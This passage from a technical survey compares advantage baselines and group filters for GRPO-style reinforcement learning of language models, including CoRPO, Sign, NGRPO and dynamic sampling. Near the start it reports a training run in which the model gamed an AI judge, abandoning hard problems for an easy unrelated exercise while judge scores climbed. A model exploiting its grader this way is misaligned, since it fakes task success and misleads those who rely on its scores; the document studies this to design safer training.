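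On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for GRPO with pass/fail rewards. Across five models and six benchmarks, the method won 28 of 30 comparisons. Tests on the 7-billion-parameter model show where the gain came from:

| Reward | Best OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 46.3% |
| Pass/fail multiplied by the reasoning score | 46.7% |
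| Separate normalization, reasoning scores over the whole group | 49.6% |
| Separate normalization, reasoning scores among correct answers only | 51.3% |

The second row is a gate that gives every wrong answer 0 and lets every correct one keep its reasoning score. It performed about as well as plain pass/fail scoring. In the third row, wrong answers also had reasoning scores of 0, so they didn't compete with each other. The gain therefore came from how the method ranks correct answers. The content of the judge's scores mattered too, since the model did worse with random scores in their place than with pass/fail rewards alone.

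The gate guards against a failure seen in a run that used only the reasoning scores, with no check on the answer. Accuracy reached 44.0% by step 300, and responses then grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's scores rose toward their maximum. On one hard number-theory problem, the model began all three sampled responses properly, then switched to the same easy, unrelated vector exercise and solved it neatly.

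This collapse is more a failure of the judge than an example of a poor group, because the judge was giving bad answers high scores. The gate worked because a separate program decided which answers were correct. A gate at 6 on the expert's own scores would not protect against this, since a bad proposal that the expert overrated would also pass.

*PAPO* also excluded training problems that a reference model had never solved, which removed many of the prompts most likely to produce poor groups. The method mainly helps in groups where every answer is correct, because it kept a training signal there that pass/fail rewards had lost. If every answer is wrong, both parts of the advantage are zero, and the model learns no more from the group than it would from pass/fail scores.

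## Putting an absolute floor under the baseline

A reward gate stops failing proposals from gaining an advantage over each other, but it also erases the difference between a bad proposal and a nearly good one. A developer can keep that difference by adjusting the baseline and leaving the rewards as they are. If the baseline never falls below the bar of 6, every failing proposal gets a negative advantage, and the worst ones get the largest penalties.

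### From a static baseline to CoRPO

The simplest version replaces the group's mean with the bar, so a proposal's advantage is its score minus 6. *The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025), an early version of the CoRPO paper, calls this a *static baseline*. It works well while the model is failing, but once most proposals pass, it reinforces every passing proposal and puts little pressure on the model to prefer an excellent one to an adequate one.

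CoRPO, short for Correctness Relative Policy Optimization, uses the bar or the group's mean, whichever is higher:

$$b = \max\big(B,\ \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big), \qquad A_i = r_i - b.$$

The bar now acts as a *floor*, a fixed reward level that the baseline can't fall below. The table compares the three baselines without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Rewards | Group mean | Static baseline of 6 | CoRPO with a floor of 6 |
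|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 4 (poor) | −0.75, −0.75, +0.25, +1.25 | −4, −4, −3, −2 | −4, −4, −3, −2 |
| 2, 2, 3, 9 (mixed) | −2, −2, −1, +5 | −4, −4, −3, +3 | −4, −4, −3, +3 |
| 7, 7, 8, 9 (good) | −0.75, −0.75, +0.25, +1.25 | +1, +1, +2, +3 | −0.75, −0.75, +0.25, +1.25 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | all 0 | all −2 | all −2 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | all 0 | all +3 | all 0 |

CoRPO behaves like the static baseline when the group's mean reward is below the threshold, and like a plain group mean otherwise. Garg and Venkatesh call these two regimes correctness-seeking and preference-seeking. The regime depends on each prompt's group mean, so a model can learn to pass on hard prompts while it learns to excel on easy ones.

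A failure can never get a positive advantage, because its reward is below $B$ and the baseline is at least $B$. This also holds in mixed groups. In the group of 2, 2, 5 and 9, the 5 had a positive advantage under GRPO, but with the floor it gets −1. The two numbers proposed earlier for tracking reinforced failures, $F$ and $W$, are therefore always zero under CoRPO, so a developer can't use them to judge whether the floor improved the model.

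A smaller change is to keep the group's mean and add a fixed offset to it. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) places CoRPO in the same family as this method and recommends an offset of 0.01 for rewards of 0 and 1. But the baseline still moves with the group's mean, so the offset offers no absolute guarantee. To stop GRPO from reinforcing the 4 in the poor group, the offset would have to be at least 1.25, which would also stop GRPO from reinforcing the 9 in the good group.

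### Why a floor conflicts with the division

A developer can't simply add a floor to GRPO's usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In ordinary GRPO, the distances from the mean shrink along with the spread of the rewards, which keeps the advantages within the square-root limit. Distances from a floor don't shrink this way, so dividing them by a small standard deviation produces very large advantages. Dividing the poor group's new advantages by its standard deviation of 0.83 gives −4.8, −4.8, −3.6 and −2.4. In the near-tie of 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the first three proposals would get about −69 and the last about −67. Four proposals that all scored 2 have no spread, so with a constant of 0.0001 in the denominator, each would get −40,000.

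So it matters whether Garg and Venkatesh used the division in the GRPO runs they compared with CoRPO. Their paper includes a normalization term in the advantage but leaves it out of the analysis. For both methods, their algorithm and worked example only subtract the baseline. They trained with verl, an open-source library, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* gives a setting that turns the division off. They also report that advantages became very small when the model's ratings clustered together, which the division would have prevented.

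Most likely, neither method divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation. This makes the comparison cleaner, because only the baseline differs, but it doesn't show whether CoRPO beats GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, which includes that division.

### Keeping the expected update unbiased

The static baseline is a constant, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. CoRPO's baseline changes it slightly because it uses the group's mean, which includes the response's own reward.

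With a plain group mean, this only scales every advantage by the same factor. With a floor, the factor applies only in groups whose mean is above the floor. A high-scoring response is more likely to pull the mean above the floor, so differences between high rewards change the advantage slightly less than differences between low ones, but better responses still get higher advantages on average.

A developer can remove the distortion by applying the floor to the mean of the *other* responses:

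$$b_i = \max\Big(B,\ \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big).$$

If four proposals score 2, 6, 9 and 10, the average of the other three scores is 8.33 for the first proposal, 7 for the second, 6 for the third and 5.67 for the fourth. The floor raises only the last average, to 6, so the advantages are −6.33, −1, +3 and +4. No failure can get a positive advantage under this rule either.

This floor is unbiased, so its average update points in the same direction as GRPO's without the division, and it can still favour proposals that score 4. Like any high baseline, it mainly makes the model slower to settle on whatever it happened to sample.

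Clipping breaks this equivalence. As *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains, a baseline can flip the sign of an advantage and so change which clipping limit applies. This matters here because a floor flips many signs. Garg and colleagues avoided the issue by making a single update from each batch.

### How much CoRPO improved the trained models

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO on the task where they had counted reinforced failures. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B as a verifier that rates two candidate answers, with ordinal rewards from −2 to 1. In their worked example, the floor under the baseline is 0, so the mistaken judgement with a reward of −1, which GRPO reinforced, gets an advantage of −1 under CoRPO.

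The coding run used 4,890 training samples and 8 responses per prompt. The table shows pass@16, the share of test pairs that the model judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test after training on coding | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 196 pairs | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics, 157 pairs | 88.8% | 90.1% |

These differences are tiny, with CoRPO losing by about one pair on coding and winning by about two on mathematics. With 157 pairs, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 2.4 points, and Garg and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. They also trained on mathematics, using 3,507 samples and 16 responses per prompt, and CoRPO then did better than GRPO on coding. Two results in the same direction are more encouraging than one, but they don't establish a reliable gain.

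Pass@16 is also a strange measure for a choice between two answers. A verifier guessing at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, beating every model in the table. The measure mainly detects pairs on which a model is consistently wrong. A method that keeps the model's judgements varied can score well without making a typical judgement more accurate.

The earlier version of the paper, in which the model rated answers on a ten-point scale, is the only one of the two comparisons that tells us about the static baseline. Combining the subsets that Garg and Venkatesh list separately gives these pass@16 scores:

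| Test after training on coding | GRPO | Static baseline | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer correct, coding (196 pairs) | 86.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Both correct or both incorrect, coding (98 pairs) | 69.4% | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| One answer correct, mathematics (157 pairs) | 80.3% | 83.4% | 81.5% |

Both kinds of absolute standard did somewhat worse than GRPO on the training task and better on the other two. But the static baseline matched or beat CoRPO on every row, so these results don't support the switch to the group's mean. The case for the switch rests on the training curves, which show that positive updates increasingly outweighed negative ones under the static baseline as the model improved, while the ratio levelled off under CoRPO.

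CoRPO is also slow to start on hard tasks. When nearly every response fails, nearly every advantage is negative, and Garg and Venkatesh found that CoRPO's smaller positive signal slowed learning on the training task. They made the updates larger by reducing the rating scale from ten points to four. This raised average accuracy per attempt on the coding pairs from 37% to 56%, although pass@16 fell from 85% to 83%. The gain in average accuracy was much larger than any difference in pass@16 between the baselines.

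Another measurement suggests that the methods do learn differently. Garg and Venkatesh ranked correct solutions by how likely they were before training, then checked how much more likely each became. GRPO favoured solutions that were already likely, and did so more as training went on. CoRPO raised likely and unlikely ones by similar amounts. This fits the theory that a higher baseline delays commitment, though the result comes from one training set-up.

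### Fixed references for binary rewards

Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO never reinforces a response that failed the check, so a floor has nothing to correct. It can still add a training signal from groups in which every response fails.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, studied the simplest fixed reference, which they call the *Sign* advantage:

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1.$$

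A correct response gets an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one gets −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. This is the same as setting the static baseline to 0.5 and doubling every advantage.

They prove that penalising all-wrong groups helps on average. Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a prompt and $q = 1 - p$ its chance of failure. All $G$ responses fail with probability $q^G$. The average gradient of the log-probability over wrong responses is $\nabla \log q$, which equals $-\nabla p / q$. Multiplying by the advantage of −1 gives the contribution of all-wrong groups to the expected update:

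$$q^G \cdot (-1) \cdot \left(-\frac{\nabla p}{q}\right) \;=\; q^{G-1}\,\nabla p \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big(1 - q^G\big).$$

The last expression contains $1 - q^G$, the probability that at least one of $G$ responses succeeds. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the update as raising pass@$G$. For a single prompt, this update has the same direction as one that raises $p$. Across prompts, the factor $q^{G-1}$ gives more weight to hard prompts.

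The theorem is weaker than it seems because it describes only an average over many groups. Any one all-wrong group may still move probability from one wrong answer to another. The useful part of the expected update also depends on $\nabla p$, which is close to zero when the model almost never succeeds. Ordinary group-mean centring has an expected update in the direction of $\nabla p$ too, although that update comes entirely from mixed groups.

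The experiments used the model Qwen3.5-9B and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 steps. Nie and colleagues compared their method with a group-mean baseline they call "DrGRPO". That name normally refers to a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but their version does, so it computes advantages the same way as ordinary GRPO.

They also tested TASA, the *threshold-anchored signed advantage*. It measures each response's distance from a threshold, then scales the distances so that the positive advantages in a group add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. In an all-wrong group of four, each response gets an advantage of −0.25.

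| Advantage | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 73.8% (seven seeds) | 85.8% (five seeds) |
| TASA | 45.9% (seven seeds) | not tested |
| Group mean with division | 28.4% (seven seeds) | 81.7% (seven seeds) |
| Before training | 25.5% | 25.5% |

The 45-point gap in groups of four is too large to be chance, since the worst Sign run scored 64.6% and the best group-mean run 30.6%. In one logged group-mean run, 69% of groups were silent, and in about four in five of those, every sample was wrong. TASA's result supports the view that the signal from silent groups matters, because TASA learned more than the group mean with division even though its expected update is smaller by Nie and colleagues' calculation.

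With groups of eight, most of the gap disappears. The lowest Sign score, 82.6%, was still above the highest group-mean score, 82.2%, but doubling the group size raised the group-mean score by 53 points and the Sign score by only 12. (The runs with larger groups also used a shorter response limit and a different batch setting.) A developer who can generate eight responses per prompt therefore has much less to gain from a fixed reference.

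The starting accuracy of 25.5% also needs care because it comes from a test in which the model always chose its most likely next token. When Nie and colleagues sampled randomly on 200 GSM8K questions, with up to 512 tokens per response, the same untrained model scored 81.4%. It could evidently do most of the mathematics already, so much of the training gain probably came from learning to finish in the required format and length. On the sampled test, Sign reached 93.2% and the group mean 85.3%, a gap of about 8 points.

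Results on other tasks and models are mixed. On the harder MATH-500 problems, models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% when they used Sign and 32.3% when they used the group mean. Sign's three runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. On GSM8K, Sign raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 70.4% to 81.7%, but there was no group-mean run for comparison.

Nie and colleagues applied TASA only to binary rewards, but their formula also works with graded ones and avoids the conflict between a floor and the division. With a threshold of 6, the poor group's distances are 4, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 13, so the advantages are −0.31, −0.31, −0.23 and −0.15. Each proposal in the near-tie gets about −0.25 instead of −69. Nobody in these experiments tested the graded version in training.

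### Adding a comparison response to the group

A developer can also raise the baseline by adding an extra score to the group. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add one imaginary response with the highest possible reward. The model never writes this response or trains on it. It only enters the mean and the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G, r_{\max})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G, r_{\max})}.$$

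With binary rewards, each response in an all-wrong group of size $G$ now gets an advantage of $-1/\sqrt{G}$, or −0.35 in a group of eight. The imaginary response makes the standard deviation nonzero, so GRPO can still divide by it. Nan and colleagues calculate that in a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and each wrong answer's falls from −0.35 to −0.50.

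When rewards are graded, this method can still give a failure a positive advantage. Adding an imaginary 10 to the poor group raises its mean to 4.2 and gives the four proposals advantages of −0.74, −0.74, −0.40 and −0.07, so the best failure is only just below zero. If the proposals had scored 2, 2, 2 and 5, the mean would also be 4.2, but the 5 would get +0.26. One extra score has less influence in a larger group. If fifteen proposals score 2 and one scores 4, adding a 10 brings the mean only to 2.59, so the 4 still gets a positive advantage.

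Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. To keep the extra penalties from destabilising the run, they also let positive updates move a token's probability further than negative ones before clipping. On AIME 2025, first-attempt accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 10.0% for GRPO. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for GRPO, a difference of two problems.

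Testing each component shows that most of the gain did not come from the all-wrong groups. The scores below summarise performance from 1 to 256 attempts.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.3 | 81.0 |
| Imaginary response and changed clipping, all-wrong groups discarded | 30.5 | 84.4 |
| The same, all-wrong groups kept | 31.3 | 86.1 |

About three quarters of the improvement on AIME, and two thirds on AMC, another mathematics competition, appeared in runs where the model learned nothing from groups in which every response failed. In those runs the imaginary response affected only groups with at least one success, where it weakened the positive updates and strengthened the penalties.

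The extra response can also be a real one. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching a user's past questions. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the original model also answered without searching. This *anchor* response shows what the model can do without the ability being trained, so there is no reason to reinforce a response that used search but scored no higher.

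Their formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - r_{\text{anchor}} - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

As printed, the formula doesn't make the intended comparison. Suppose four searched answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the anchor scores 0.3. Every searched answer beats the anchor, but after subtracting both the anchor's 0.3 and the mean of 0.6, all four have negative advantages. The formula imposes an extra penalty on prompts that the original model already answers well.

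Even so, including the anchor improved results. The average score rose from 0.439 to 0.481 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 0.474 to 0.526 for the 7-billion-parameter version, with a similar gain for Gemma3-4B. Because the formula mixes two baselines, the gain may come from lower advantages in general rather than from the comparison with the anchor.

A clearer design would use the anchor as the floor, with a baseline of $\max(r_{\text{anchor}}, \text{mean})$. If the model's research proposal without a literature search scored 3, the poor group would get −1, −1, 0 and +1. The sample that scored 4 is still below the bar, and it is reinforced only because the search improved on what the model could already do. An anchor sets a standard for progress and suits a developer who has no trustworthy bar. Using a stronger teacher model's report as the anchor would set a higher standard.

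### When most updates are penalties

Under GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero. With a floor of 6, the poor group's advantages sum to −13, and none is positive. Most groups may look like this early in training. Research on GRPO suggests two ways heavy penalties can damage a model.

One drawback of penalizing incorrect responses is that it can make correct ones less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this *Lazy Likelihood Displacement* in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update and measured how much the probability of the correct answers changed. They restored the model before the next question. The correct answers became only slightly more likely on some questions, and less likely on others. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties, the probability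 gains on many of the worst-affected questions were several times larger.

The cause is that wrong answers share steps with right ones. If a wrong solution sets up the equation correctly but makes a mistake in the last line, GRPO penalises the whole solution, including the set-up. The worst cases were wrong answers that were nearly correct. The same problem applies to the 4 in the poor group, which may be the proposal most like a 9. A floor penalises the 4 less than the 2s, but still lowers the probability of every token in it.

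Penalties aren't always harmful, though. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the positive updates alone gave an average score 1.3% lower than GRPO's. Deng and colleagues' remedy keeps the penalties and weakens them only on the tokens that most reduce the probability of correct answers.

The damage can build up over a long run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct responses was flat at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward was still rising during that decline, so tracking it alone would have given no warning until late in the run. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found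 the same documents as a correct response, so penalizing wrong responses increasingly penalized good searches too.

The other danger is that the model stops writing coherent text. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, saw search agents start producing garbled mixtures of letters and symbols, then repeat single words. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalties kept pushing the model away from well-formed but incorrect answers, with too few positive updates to keep its writing fluent.

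The CalibAdv method reduces the penalty on search steps that found useful documents. It also scales up the positive advantages on the final answer until their total matches that of the negative ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, adding this rebalancing to the other changes cut the share of nearly nonsensical outputs from 6.7% to zero, while the average answer score rose only from 56.3 to 56.7. In a separate test, giving positive advantages less weight led to collapse, and giving them more made training stable but limited the reward.

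None of these experiments used a floor, and several involved agents that read outside documents as they worked, which makes training less stable. They show a risk for CoRPO, though Garg and colleagues didn't report seeing this problem in their own runs. There is closer evidence from Nan and colleagues, who found that training with fixed advantages of 0.1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones could collapse, and the number of problems solved fell sharply.

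The available repairs are least useful in poor groups, where a floor has the largest effect. Deng and colleagues' token weights need a correct answer in the group for comparison. CalibAdv uses successful attempts to identify useful documents, and it can't scale up positive advantages when there are none. A poor group has no successes, so a developer who uses a floor there has to limit the penalties directly, for example with TASA's fixed total or a smaller weight on negative advantages. Rising entropy and a falling probability of known good responses are worth tracking as early signs of trouble.

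### Choosing the bar

Garg and Venkatesh set the bar at the lowest acceptable reward. Raising it further in the hope of faster improvement would be a mistake, because training has nothing to reinforce when no response clears the bar. With a bar of 10, for example, the mixed group gets −8, −8, −7 and −1, so training penalises even the excellent proposal that scored 9.

A higher floor also adds noise. In the poor group, a floor of 6 gives the four proposals an average advantage of −3.25, while their scores differ by at most 2 points. This shared penalty cancels out only over many samples. A floor of 9 nearly doubles the penalty, to −6.25, without changing the differences between proposals. Nan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the baseline further by adding more imaginary top scores. Their AIME summary score fell from 31.3 with one imaginary score to 28.9 with four.

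If the floor is too low, training still reinforces poor responses. A floor of 3 gives the poor group advantages of −1, −1, 0 and +1, so training again reinforces the response that scored 4. This may be a sensible first stage for a weak model. A developer could start with a floor that some responses in most groups can reach, then raise it to 6 as the model improves. The early stage would reinforce some failures, but it would also give the model positive examples to learn from.

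No choice of baseline can replace those examples. Nie and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model that almost never solved most of its training problems. The Sign advantage penalised its failures for 200 steps, and its accuracy stayed at 17.4%.

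## Filtering out poor groups

A developer can also drop a poor group from training and sample another prompt in its place. Such filters are common, but many check only whether the rewards in a group differ, so a poor group still passes if its samples receive different low rewards.

### Dynamic sampling

The best-known filter is *dynamic sampling*, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. The algorithm keeps a group only if

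$$0 < \#\{\text{correct responses}\} < G,$$

and it samples new prompts until the batch is full.

With a pass/fail reward, the discarded groups contribute nothing to the update, so any gain has to come from the groups that replace them. If 60% of the groups in a batch of 512 prompts contribute nothing, the model learns from about 205 prompts with GRPO and 512 with dynamic sampling. Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned about prompts that the model had already mastered, which become more common as training goes on and leave fewer prompts to learn from.

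Plain GRPO training of a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30% on AIME 2024. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. However, each change was tested only on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have divided the total gain differently.

Silent groups can matter if training includes a KL penalty or makes several passes over one batch. On a synthetic task in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups failed completely at the start, and GRPO did substantially worse when it ignored silent groups. The paper suggests that on later passes these groups pull the model back toward the policy that sampled them.

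### Testing the best reward

DAPO's rule counts correct answers, but a graded reward doesn't mark answers as correct or incorrect. A natural substitute is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same, as *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) does. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on writing database queries, keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.000001. That works when the reward only records whether a query returned the right result. But the rewards in the poor group of research proposals have a standard deviation of 0.83, and even those in the near-tie have one of 0.043, so this filter would keep both groups.

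The filter has to compare the group's best reward with the bar $B$:

$$\text{keep the group if}\quad \max_i r_i \ge B \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i r_i > \min_i r_i.$$

| Rewards | Spread filter | Best-reward filter with a bar of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 4 (poor) | keep | discard |
| 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 (near-tie) | keep | discard |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 (silent) | discard | discard |
| 2, 2, 3, 9 (mixed) | keep | keep |
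| 7, 7, 8, 9 (good) | keep | keep |

If a developer copied DAPO's rule exactly and counted every proposal that passes the bar as correct, the rule would discard the good group too, because all four of its proposals pass. The group's scores still show that the 9 is better than the 7s, so a developer who wants excellent proposals should keep the group.

Filtering on a group's average reward is a poor substitute for filtering on its best reward. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), on a model that reads documents, describes a filter that removes prompts whose average reward is very low, since they may be unlearnable or have faulty reference answers. But such a filter could also remove a group that contains an excellent proposal. If fifteen proposals score 2 and one scores 9, the average is 2.44, lower than the poor group's 2.75.

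The filter must also discard whole groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no accuracy gain from dynamic sampling, but the version it describes can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. Removing the 9 from the mixed group would leave 2, 2 and 3, and GRPO would then reinforce the 3.

The best-reward filter doesn't stop training from reinforcing failed samples in the groups it keeps. In the group with rewards of 2, 2, 5 and 9, the 5 still gets an advantage of +0.17. A developer can fix this by applying the gate first. An ordinary spread filter then discards every poor group.

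Grading mistakes are a harder problem, because one overrated proposal is enough to keep a poor group. Suppose the expert wrongly passes 5% of failing proposals. If every proposal in a group deserves to fail, the filter will keep about 19% of groups of four and 56% of groups of 16. On very hard prompts, most of the groups the filter keeps may be poor ones kept by mistake, so a second grader should check the best response before training uses it.

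### Whether all-wrong groups do harm

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on all-wrong groups. They started with a plain policy gradient that gave correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, with no baseline, then removed some groups or added parts of GRPO. In each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems.

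On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing all-wrong groups produced the largest gain in training reward. Removing all-correct groups helped little, and so did dividing by the standard deviation. The final models had these average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of +1 and −1, all groups | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, without all-wrong and all-correct groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |
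| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts on which every answer is wrong, but one of their own results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the training signal from exactly the groups that the second method filters out, yet that change alone didn't improve the training reward. The experiment is better evidence that penalising all-wrong groups did harm in this setting than that ignoring them explains GRPO's success.

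Nie and colleagues' Sign advantage also gives +1 and −1, and it beat the group mean by 45 points in groups of four. That seems to contradict even this narrower finding, but the two papers made different comparisons. Nie and colleagues compared penalising all-wrong groups with getting no signal from them, while Xiong and colleagues compared training with and without those penalties. Training on all-wrong groups may help when there is little else to learn from but hurt when there are plenty of mixed groups.

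The batch sizes support this explanation. Nie and colleagues used only four groups per update, and 69% of the groups in their logged group-mean run were silent. If silence were independent across groups, about 23% of updates would have had no signal. At the same rate, a batch of 1,024 prompts would contain about 315 informative groups.

All-wrong groups also contribute disproportionately little to the update. For a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, they make up 66% of groups of four but account for only 36% of the Sign advantage's expected update.

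A developer with only a few groups per update therefore has good reason to try a fixed reference, while one with hundreds can discard the groups in which every sample is wrong and still have enough left to train on. Nie and colleagues leave a direct comparison with dynamic sampling to future work.

### The cost of discarded groups

The model has to write a group's responses before a filter can discard them. The table shows how many responses the model must write, on average, for each group the filter keeps. It uses the earlier formula for the share of silent groups, $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate.

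| Pass rate | Silent groups of 4 | Responses per kept group of 4 | Silent groups of 16 | Responses per kept group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 0.003% | 16 |
| 10% | 66% | 12 | 19% | 20 |
| 2% | 92% | 52 | 72% | 58 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | about 1,000 | 98.4% | about 1,000 |

For hard prompts, filtering requires sampling close to $1/p$ responses whatever the group size, where $p$ is the chance that a response succeeds, because the model has to produce one success. The best-reward filter requires about the same number on these prompts, but $p$ is then the chance that a response reaches the reward threshold.

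Applying the formula to a model's average accuracy underestimates the share of silent groups, because some prompts are nearly always solved and others almost never. Nie and colleagues calculated that if a model had 25% accuracy on every problem, 32% of its groups of four would be silent. In their logged run, 69.25% were silent, with 54.75% all wrong and 14.5% all correct. At that rate, dynamic sampling would have had to generate about 3.3 groups for every one it kept.

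Larger groups don't remove the problem. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), every response was wrong in nearly 45% of groups of 16 early in training, and in about 35% at the end. Two runs in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) used groups of four and didn't replace discarded groups. At the last logged iteration, one run kept 432 of 1,152 responses and the other kept 240.

Whether the extra sampling is worthwhile depends on whether a developer measures training time or the amount of sampling. Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time, because it needed fewer updates. In their kind of system, the slowest responses largely determine how long generation takes, so extra prompts add little time. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that reported training steps usually leave out the extra sampling, and that the true number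 of sampling steps can be about five times the reported number.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget of generated tokens and counted tokens from discarded groups toward it. On small Qwen3 models, dynamic sampling finished 1.8 percentage points behind GRPO. If an expert scores the responses, the developer also has to pay for scoring the groups that the filter discards.

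The filter is most likely to remove the hardest prompts. Suppose the model solves half of its prompts 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. With groups of four, only about 8% of the groups the filter keeps come from the hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this and samples more responses to difficult prompts instead of giving every prompt the same number.

For pass/fail rewards, this criticism applies equally to GRPO without a filter, since groups whose samples all get the same reward provide no training signal. With graded rewards, filtering does lose information, because a discarded poor group could have provided a useful signal. Experiments on robot-control models in *Prism-GRPO* (2026) suggest how large this loss is. The paper adds a quality score to the pass/fail reward, so that samples with the same outcome can still get different rewards. When the score's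 weight was below 1, training on two tasks reached a target success rate with 41% to 56% fewer attempts.

The score could also have distinguished between successful attempts, so these savings don't measure the value of failed groups alone. Random scores also brought the all-failure groups back into training, but those runs never reached the target on one task and reached it on the other only at low weights. Before discarding poor groups, a developer should therefore check whether higher-scoring failures are closer to success.

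### Bias among the groups that remain

Yang and colleagues showed that correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average when only mixed groups remain. The table gives the figures for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, with groups of eight and no division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Reward minus true average | Average advantage, all groups | Average advantage, mixed groups only |
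|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

The correct answer gets +0.79 instead of +0.90 because the group's mean includes its own reward, which reduces every advantage by an eighth on average. Discarding silent groups barely changes this figure, since a correct answer to a hard prompt is almost never in an all-correct group. It affects wrong answers much more, because they are often in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. For prompts that the model solves 90% of the time, correct and wrong answers swap roles, and a correct answer gets +0.17 instead of +0.10.

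Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. On very hard prompts, with a pass rate below $1/G$, correct answers still get too small an advantage.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, derive the effect of the filter directly. A correct answer is in a silent group only if the other $G-1$ answers are also correct, and a wrong answer only if the others are also wrong. Leaving out those zeros multiplies the average advantages of correct and wrong answers by

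$$\alpha^+ = \frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha^- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

In the example, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. Gan and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling therefore teaches the model to avoid wrong answers to hard prompts more than to repeat correct ones. But the advantages in each mixed group still sum to zero, so the total push toward correct answers equals the total push away from wrong ones. Replacing the silent groups multiplies both totals by the same factor, about 1.76 here.

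Their remedy doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of a group is correct. It beat the other methods by about 5 percentage points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks, with both 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. The results support stronger positive updates on hard prompts, but they don't show that the gain came from correcting a bias caused by filtering. With graded rewards, a developer would have to apply the doubling only to responses above the bar, because otherwise it could double the advantage of a failed response.

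With graded rewards, filtering can change the direction of the average update. Suppose proposals for one prompt score 2, 4 or 9, with the probabilities below. The table gives the average advantage in groups of four, without dividing by the standard deviation and counting a discarded group as zero.

| Score | Probability | No filter | Best-reward filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −1.13 | −0.64 |
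| 4 | 40% | +0.38 | −0.23 |
| 9 | 10% | +4.13 | +4.13 |

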